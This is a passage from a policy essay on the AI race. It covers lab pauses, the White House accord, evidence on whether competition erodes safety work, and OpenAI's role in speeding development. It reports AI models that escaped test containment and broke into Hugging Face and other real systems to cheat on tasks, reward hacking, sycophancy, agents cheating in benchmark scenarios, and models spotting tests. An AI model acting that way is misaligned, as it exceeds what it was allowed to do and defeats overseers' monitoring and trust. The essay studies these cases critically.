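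Karpf makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

How well the charge fits depends on the rule. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, so compulsory audits would favour the companies already in front. A speed limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so a leader who wanted only protection would have little reason to ask for one. But a rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the leaders' advantage. Amodei wants both audits and speed limits, and the proposals alone don't show his motives.

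In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and slow progress at the frontier as a whole. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's leaked October draft bill had troubled its critics because it would have overridden so much state law. Leaving states this freedom was therefore a concession on the point where the charge of self-interest was strongest.

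The leaders may also have had a simpler, commercial motive. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Even if that is why the leaders spoke up, it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea, but it is a reason to look at what they gave up.

### What the companies did

OpenAI had already paused training once before Amodei wrote his essay. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that pause to July. OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions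 while searching federal websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

These pauses probably set OpenAI back somewhat, and Altman also put off selling shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Pacing is supposed to slow a company down before that happens, and a company that waits for a failure is relying on it being small.

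The government did not want to make these pauses a rule. Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense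 to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Karpf's worry about who hires the evaluators applies here too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, appears under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?", though Avani Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

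On 30 November, Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei wrote that this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore a better example of pacing than OpenAI's pauses, although it is short. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, puts it at no less than six weeks.

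Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit. If such a model appears every six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and by less in practice because older models can continue the research. But the effect grows as AI speeds up its own development, and it would be large in the runaway self-improvement that Amodei fears. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the wait would double it. However quickly the models improved, there could be at most about 26 generations a year.

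For each of these measures, the company that adopted it also controls who can check it:

| Measure | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI's training pauses** | OpenAI, which decides when its safeguards are good enough |
| **White House Accord** | Auditors whom each company hires, and a committee of its own board |
| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | The evaluators themselves, for as long as Anthropic lets them in |
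| **Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait** | The same evaluators, if they can see its training runs and research |

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The paper proposes two principles for all frontier labs: there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a lab should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new capability threshold. Altman had already told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026).

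They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This resembles Brockman's "better red than dead" email of 2018, except that the condition is now human control instead of a rival's progress. They want limits on the race but still defend competition between companies, partly because it helps to prevent a concentration of power, which was the main fear of OpenAI's founders.

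A shared ceiling could weaken the incentive to race in a way that a general slowdown doesn't. If no lab is allowed to build a system far beyond human ability, the winner can't gain a decisive advantage, and a lab loses less by coming second. In the two-lab example, raising the value of second place from 0 to 50 was enough to make mutual caution stable.

Altman and Brockman would raise the ceiling, though, as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He goes too far, because requiring labs to demonstrate safeguards would stop any lab that couldn't, provided that someone outside the lab judged the demonstration.

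Downes also notes that the essay refers to perplexity as a standard of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Labs can calculate perplexity easily and exactly, but two models with the same score can have very different abilities after further training, and the scores don't measure how either model compares with a person. The labs would need to agree on a better test, where to set the limits and who should apply them. Until they do, each lab decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

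## Does competition reduce safety work in practice?

A joint slowdown is worth having only if competition makes companies less careful. The race models predict that it does, at least when the race is close. Many people in the field agree. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports researchers' view that the leading companies are too focused on racing while safety falls behind. But models and opinions can't show how real companies behave.

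### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be how much money, staff and computing power each company gives to safety work, and whether that share falls when a rival catches up. Companies publish very little of this, so outsiders mostly have to judge by signs such as how long testers get with a new model, whether a company delays a release to fix a problem, and whether it keeps its promises.

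A company with no rivals can still have accidents. It can set up a computer wrongly, misjudge a new technology, or hurry because a product earns nothing until it is on sale. So blaming competition for an accident requires showing that the company would have taken more care if its rivals had been further behind. An internal message that gave a rival's launch as the reason for skipping a test would be good evidence. Comparing a company before and after a rival caught up would also help, but in AI the models, the tests and the size of the companies have all changed at the same time.

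### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

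One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promised computing power would come evenly over the four years or mostly in the last one. The promise also covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total then quadrupled, the promised amount would be only a twentieth of the new total. OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the work a small and shrinking share of its computing power, but it closed the team after ten months.

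Sutskever and Leike left that May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasize testing models in development over theories about future ones. OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so people, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its wider research. Other safety researchers left too, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August.

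OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about the 20%, and nobody has shown that it kept the promise. It is less certain that competition caused the team's shortage of chips. Products and safety research needed the same chips, and OpenAI's products competed with Google's and Anthropic's. But most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Office politics therefore explains some of the shortage, and even a company without competitors might have put products that earn money ahead of safety research.

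### Shorter tests and late safety reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One said, in a passage that techyes reproduces, that OpenAI had planned the launch celebration before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

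In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave testers. They had only days to test its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its 2023 release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The account came from eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

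Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

The Financial Times report is some of the best evidence that competition reduces safety work, because insiders described a specific cut and named the rivals behind it. They were anonymous, though, and comparing o3's testing with GPT-4's exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, while o3 followed several similar models within months, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. The report also found that OpenAI had only partly kept a promise to check whether someone could give a model dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon, by training it further. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Automation is a weaker defense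 here, because faster testing doesn't make up for leaving newer models out of this check.

Some companies have also released models before publishing the reports that describe their safety tests:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro** | March 2025 | April 2025 | The first release was experimental |
| **OpenAI's GPT-4.1** | April 2025 | None of its own | It wasn't a frontier model |
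| **xAI's Grok 4** | July 2025 | August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities |

When a report is late, outsiders can't look for gaps until many people are already using the model, even if the company ran the tests. Google and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports for all significant new models, so their explanations depend on what counts as a significant release. None of the three companies said it was short of time because of a rival.

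Testing before release can also come too late, because a company's own staff use a model first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a survey in which OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their work after its staff had begun using the model widely. Two companies reported how long they had given any outside tester with a model before release, and both selected "two to three weeks".

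### What the investigations of the 2026 incidents blamed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes. Training had rewarded similar cheating, and the models kept trying even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards that protect its customers to these internal tests. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July didn't know how serious those signs were.

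The missing safeguards are the most revealing of these causes because OpenAI knew of a useful precaution and didn't take it. The company already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and it used this on many other training runs. It says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) doesn't mention pressure to release models. It explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which would make this an error of judgement. But it also estimates that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A company in a hurry has an obvious reason to limit a precaution that needs so much computing power.

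Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They could therefore study how the models behaved, but not the decisions managers had made in the spring. They didn't blame competition, but given those limits, this is only weak evidence that competition played no part.

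The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

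This account links haste to the kind of precaution that was missing in July. It doesn't show who or what OpenAI was hurrying to beat, and companies set deadlines for many reasons. But OpenAI's models compete directly with Anthropic's and Google's, and a late release gives customers time to go elsewhere, so competition is probably part of the explanation.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, put more of the blame on the company's method. He resigned in the autumn and wrote that OpenAI works by "trial and error", which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models improve. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. A company could use trial and error even without rivals, but competition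 makes the method harder to give up, because the alternative is to wait to use a model until the company understands it.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It didn't find that they had tried to hide their actions. The incidents look more like the result of carelessness and imperfect alignment than of a deliberate cut in safety work, although Anthropic was investigating itself.

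Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. He also thinks commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. Similar failures at several companies could come from the pressure they share, or equally from a technology none of them understands well enough.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work makes a company more competitive. The best example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which alignment researchers developed and which helped to make ChatGPT possible. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Paul Christiano, tested the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. Applying the method to a full-sized model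 took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so companies had good reason to adopt it without a regulator requiring them to.

Customers also want AI agents that do what they are told. An agent that fakes the result of a software test wastes its user's money, and one that deletes the wrong files can lose its maker a contract. As agents take on longer jobs, people can check less of the work themselves, so reliability should become more valuable. Amodei says that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. Its growth is consistent with that, though we can't tell from it how much more Anthropic might have earned by being less careful.

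But what customers like can differ from what is safe. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The same kind of feedback that makes a model helpful had also rewarded it for telling people what they wanted to hear. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

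Users can at least see flattery. When they can't see a precaution and it raises a product's price or delays its release, a company will take it only out of concern for other people, fear of the law or fear of a scandal.

Companies do sometimes delay or restrict their models for safety, despite competition. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and it put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also delayed its Astra model. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own safety policy may have required it to stop developing the models involved. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, before releasing a version with more safeguards. The OpenAI example suggests that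 it may take an incident like July's, and pressure from a company's own safety policy, to make a company hold back.

### Why companies under the same pressure differ

Competition alone doesn't seem to decide how careful a company is, since close competitors get different safety grades. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

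The index is more useful for ranking companies than for measuring the effect of a race. Its reviewers relied mostly on public information, so a company that does good safety work but doesn't publish it scores badly. They couldn't check companies' claims or see how much any of them spent on protecting its models from theft. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for limits on AI.

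The four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Some made their promises conditional on what rivals do, which is direct evidence that competition affects those companies' precautions.

The security company Gray Swan has measured how models behave instead of what companies publish. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The range was from 0.8% of runs to 62.8%:

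| Company | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| **OpenAI** | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| **xAI** | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

These results are strong evidence that competition doesn't push every company down to the same standard. OpenAI's model cheated least and was also among the most capable in the world, so a company can make its agents much more honest, at least on these tests, and still compete. Competition alone therefore doesn't excuse a company whose model cheats half the time.

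The spread doesn't show that competition is harmless, because all the companies were racing and the data doesn't include how they would have acted otherwise. The best might have done better without rivals, and the worst might have cut corners because they were behind. The two Google models also differ by almost as much as the best and worst models in the group. Both came from one company under the same commercial pressure, so much of the variation must come from how a company trains each model and what it builds the model for.

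Cheating on a task is also only one part of safety. A model with a low score could still help someone make a weapon, and a thief could still steal it. Capable models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave better in Gray Swan's tests than in ordinary use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan has also tested safeguards for OpenAI, whose model came out best. This connection isn't evidence of bias, but it is a reason to have someone with no ties to any of the companies repeat the tests.

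### Games and other industries

Researchers can study how people behave in an artificial race, though they can't observe how AI companies would have behaved in recent years without competitors. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to respond to an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own, which is some evidence that one competitor's carelessness makes others less careful.

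A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising is more realistic and less controlled. Participants play governments and AI companies, and decide what to build, how much to spend on safety and whom to cooperate with. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what the game's facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the games unstable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The study had no comparison group without a race, and the designers had built the game around the dangers of AI, so it is better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of how often one would.

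Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins. The field is unusually well suited to such a study because a public database records objective measures of each result's quality. Their 2025 paper, *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and that scientists finished this work faster and did it less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused it. However, poor work on a protein can be corrected later, and it doesn't endanger the scientists who did it.

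Competition can also corrupt safety inspectors. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. A garage that failed a car risked losing the customer, and the people who would breathe the fumes weren't paying for the test. AI auditors face a similar temptation to be lenient when the companies they audit can choose them.

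Aviation gives evidence on both sides. American airlines began competing freely on fares and routes in 1978, and flying continued to get safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators kept setting the safety rules. But Nancy Rose's study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. Strong rules also failed to prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing was under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus and tried to cut costs and stay on schedule. The committee could establish this because it had obtained internal documents and, unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, was free to ask about management.

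English hospitals offer the clearest comparison, because the government introduced competition twice under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts partly on price. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that where there was more competition, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. Buyers could see waiting times, but hospital death rates weren't public for most of the decade. From 2006, the government fixed prices and let patients choose a hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then improved more where hospitals faced more competition.

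AI companies are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s because they compete on price, speed and published capability scores, which buyers can see, while much of their safety work is hidden.

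## Did OpenAI's founding speed up the race?

If competition makes AI companies less careful, OpenAI's founders may bear some responsibility, because they gave DeepMind a serious competitor. Critics say the founders worried about who would win a race to build superintelligence and then started one themselves. They argue that OpenAI ended DeepMind's near-monopoly, drove up researchers' pay, drew in Microsoft and then released ChatGPT, after which the large technology companies hurried to catch up.

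Musk accepts much of this. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with The Economist, he said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "resulted in knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He isn't neutral, since he runs a competitor and has sued OpenAI, but he was criticising his own decision. He also said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", which weakens his admission, because if that is true, OpenAI can't have made much difference.

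### DeepMind's plan and the price of researchers

Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI developers in a single team, according to *Book review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. He thought a single project had the best chance of making AI safe. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans and then backed OpenAI as a rival, which Mallaby calls a double-cross. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says OpenAI's founding "torpedoed" DeepMind's plan, according to Windows Central.

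DeepMind's near-monopoly is easy to exaggerate. Facebook had its own AI lab and had offered more for DeepMind than Google did, and Google Brain competed with DeepMind within Google. But few other labs had a rich backer, first-rate staff and the open aim of building AGI. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, was a rival with all three.

OpenAI also drove up researchers' pay, beginning with its bidding war with DeepMind in 2015. Musk personally recruited Sutskever from Google and called him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). OpenAI's tax return shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. But Google and Facebook had already been driving up pay before OpenAI joined the bidding. In January 2014, Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, said that a top deep-learning expert cost about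 as much as a top quarterback prospect in American football.

Which lab the researchers joined probably mattered more than their pay. OpenAI prized the engineering needed to train very large models, while Hassabis and his colleagues, in Mallaby's account, disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

### How Microsoft came in

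On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, warning that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning (Scott, 2019). Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the labs' contests to build game-playing systems. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

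Scott changed his mind when Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Microsoft had the design to work from, but copying the model still took about six months because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months by then, so it had a year to put BERT into products and build something larger. Scott wrote that Gmail's automatic sentence completion was getting "scarily good", and that he was "very, very worried".

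Nadella replied that evening, copying in the chief financial officer, and said the email explained why he wanted "to do this". Forty days later, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, puts Microsoft's later investments at $10 billion or more.

In the unredacted parts of the email, nearly everything that worried Scott was Google's work, and OpenAI was mainly the remedy, although people often cite the email as proof that OpenAI drew Microsoft into the race. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would presumably have tried to catch up by itself, and in February 2020 its own researchers announced the largest language model anyone had published. It would probably have been slower, though, because by Scott's account its core deep-learning teams were very small and their ambitions constrained.

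In 2017, according to five people familiar with the matter, Brockman and Sutskever devised a "Countries Plan" to raise money by auctioning the rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other powers. The Atlantic reported this in a September 2026 investigation, which 龙 summarises in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Amodei objected in a December 2017 email that the plan would intensify an arms race. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. The plan lapsed when Microsoft became involved, so Microsoft's money may have prevented a more dangerous race between countries while feeding the commercial one.

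### ChatGPT and Google's response

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Altman ordered OpenAI staff to fast-track a chatbot as soon as he heard that Anthropic was working on one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November 2022. Anthropic did have a chatbot, but *Book review* describes the rumour that it was about to release it as false. If so, OpenAI rushed because of a mistaken belief about a competitor, much as the United States did over the missile gap.

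Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of its AI products and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing the technology. Nadella had wanted Google to react, and when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February, he told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

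Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that the head of AI governance had overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns and some of her own to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental release.

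In April, Google merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis. Around the same time, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

This is the best-documented step in the chain. The order of events is clear, and a Google presentation shows that the company planned to accept more risk. But Google could respond so quickly only because it had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT and had chosen not to release it. At first, ChatGPT had more effect on what Google was willing to release than on what it could build. The merger and Google's later spending on its Gemini models went beyond decisions about what to release.

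### The companies that came out of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had wanted one counterweight to Google. People who had helped found or build OpenAI then started at least three more companies in pursuit of advanced AI:

| Company | Link with OpenAI | Whether it might have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2021** | Amodei and six colleagues left together in December 2020 | Unlikely in the same form, since they had worked on large models together at OpenAI |
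| **xAI, 2023** | Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018 | Quite possibly, since Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 |
| **Safe Superintelligence, 2024** | Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist | Hard to say, since he might have stayed at Google |

Distrust helped to increase both the number of rival labs and the hostility between them. Musk feared Google and later turned against Altman, and Amodei left because he didn't trust OpenAI's leadership. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. The hurried release of ChatGPT supports that view. In the 2013 model, extra teams usually increase the danger, and so does hostility between them.

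These companies added different kinds of pressure. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers while trying to raise safety standards. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reports that Musk launched xAI to "understand the true nature of the universe", though it soon had a chatbot to sell. Sutskever's company announced that it would release no product before a safe superintelligence, to protect its work from commercial pressure. It therefore didn't compete for customers at first, but it was still racing to build superintelligence.

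### The case that it would have happened anyway

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in June 2017. Anyone could use it, and several companies were soon building larger and larger language models:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2018** | GPT | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| **October 2018** | BERT-large | Google | 0.3 billion |
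| **February 2019** | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| **September 2019** | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| **October 2019** | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| **February 2020** | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| **May 2020** | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

For much of this period, someone other than OpenAI had the largest model, but the companies weren't working independently. Nvidia based its model heavily on GPT-2, and OpenAI then increased the size of the largest model tenfold in three months.

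Cheaper computing doesn't explain that jump. In 2022, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run ten times as large would take more than eight years to fall to the smaller run's original price. OpenAI got there first because it was willing to pay. Google could easily have afforded GPT-3 but wasn't convinced that the money would be well spent. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* similarly concludes that Google's labs fell behind mainly because they didn't see how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

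Public chatbots were coming without OpenAI too. Two Google researchers who had worked on LaMDA, one of them a co-inventor of the transformer, left after the company wouldn't release it. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google declared a code red only after ChatGPT, because millions of people might use it in place of Google's search engine. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have built a chatbot like that, but perhaps not so soon, and Google had good reason to put it off.

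### How much time OpenAI took away

There seems to be no published estimate of how much sooner AGI will arrive because of OpenAI. The closest is Rethink Priorities' estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90% range of five to 17 months.

That figure is a weighted average of three very different estimates. The average trend in computing power implies that a model like GPT-3 would have arrived 25 months later than it did. Allowing for the unusually large models that sometimes run ahead of the trend reduces the delay to two months. A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had sped up other labs by about a year. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, these come to 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months. The true uncertainty is wider than the stated range. The trends also include OpenAI's earlier models, so the calculation can't show what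 would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

| What OpenAI may have brought forward | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| **A model like GPT-3** | 11 months (range 5 to 17) |
| **Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models** | 6 months (range 1 to 18) |
| **A chatbot as popular as ChatGPT** | None found |
| **AGI** | None found |

The two estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. DeepMind had also begun building larger language models before GPT-3, though one of its researchers said GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought powerful language models forward by several months to two years, and that ChatGPT then made the competition to sell them much fiercer.

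Starting the race earlier may not bring superintelligence forward by the same amount of time. In the 2023 essay that defended the stop-and-assist clause, Altman argued that an early start leads to a slower takeoff, because less unused computing power has piled up. If developers had ignored large models until 2025, they might then have had enough chips to advance several stages at once. But ChatGPT helped create the demand for chips. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Without ChatGPT, fewer chips would have piled up, so a later start would probably have delayed superintelligence too.

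### Two histories without OpenAI

In the hopeful scenario without OpenAI, DeepMind stays well ahead and takes its time. This is plausible because DeepMind finished training a large language model called Gopher in December 2020 and kept it private for a year, partly out of concern about possible harm. Without ChatGPT, Google keeps holding back its chatbots, and Hassabis eventually gathers his elite scientists for the last, most dangerous steps.

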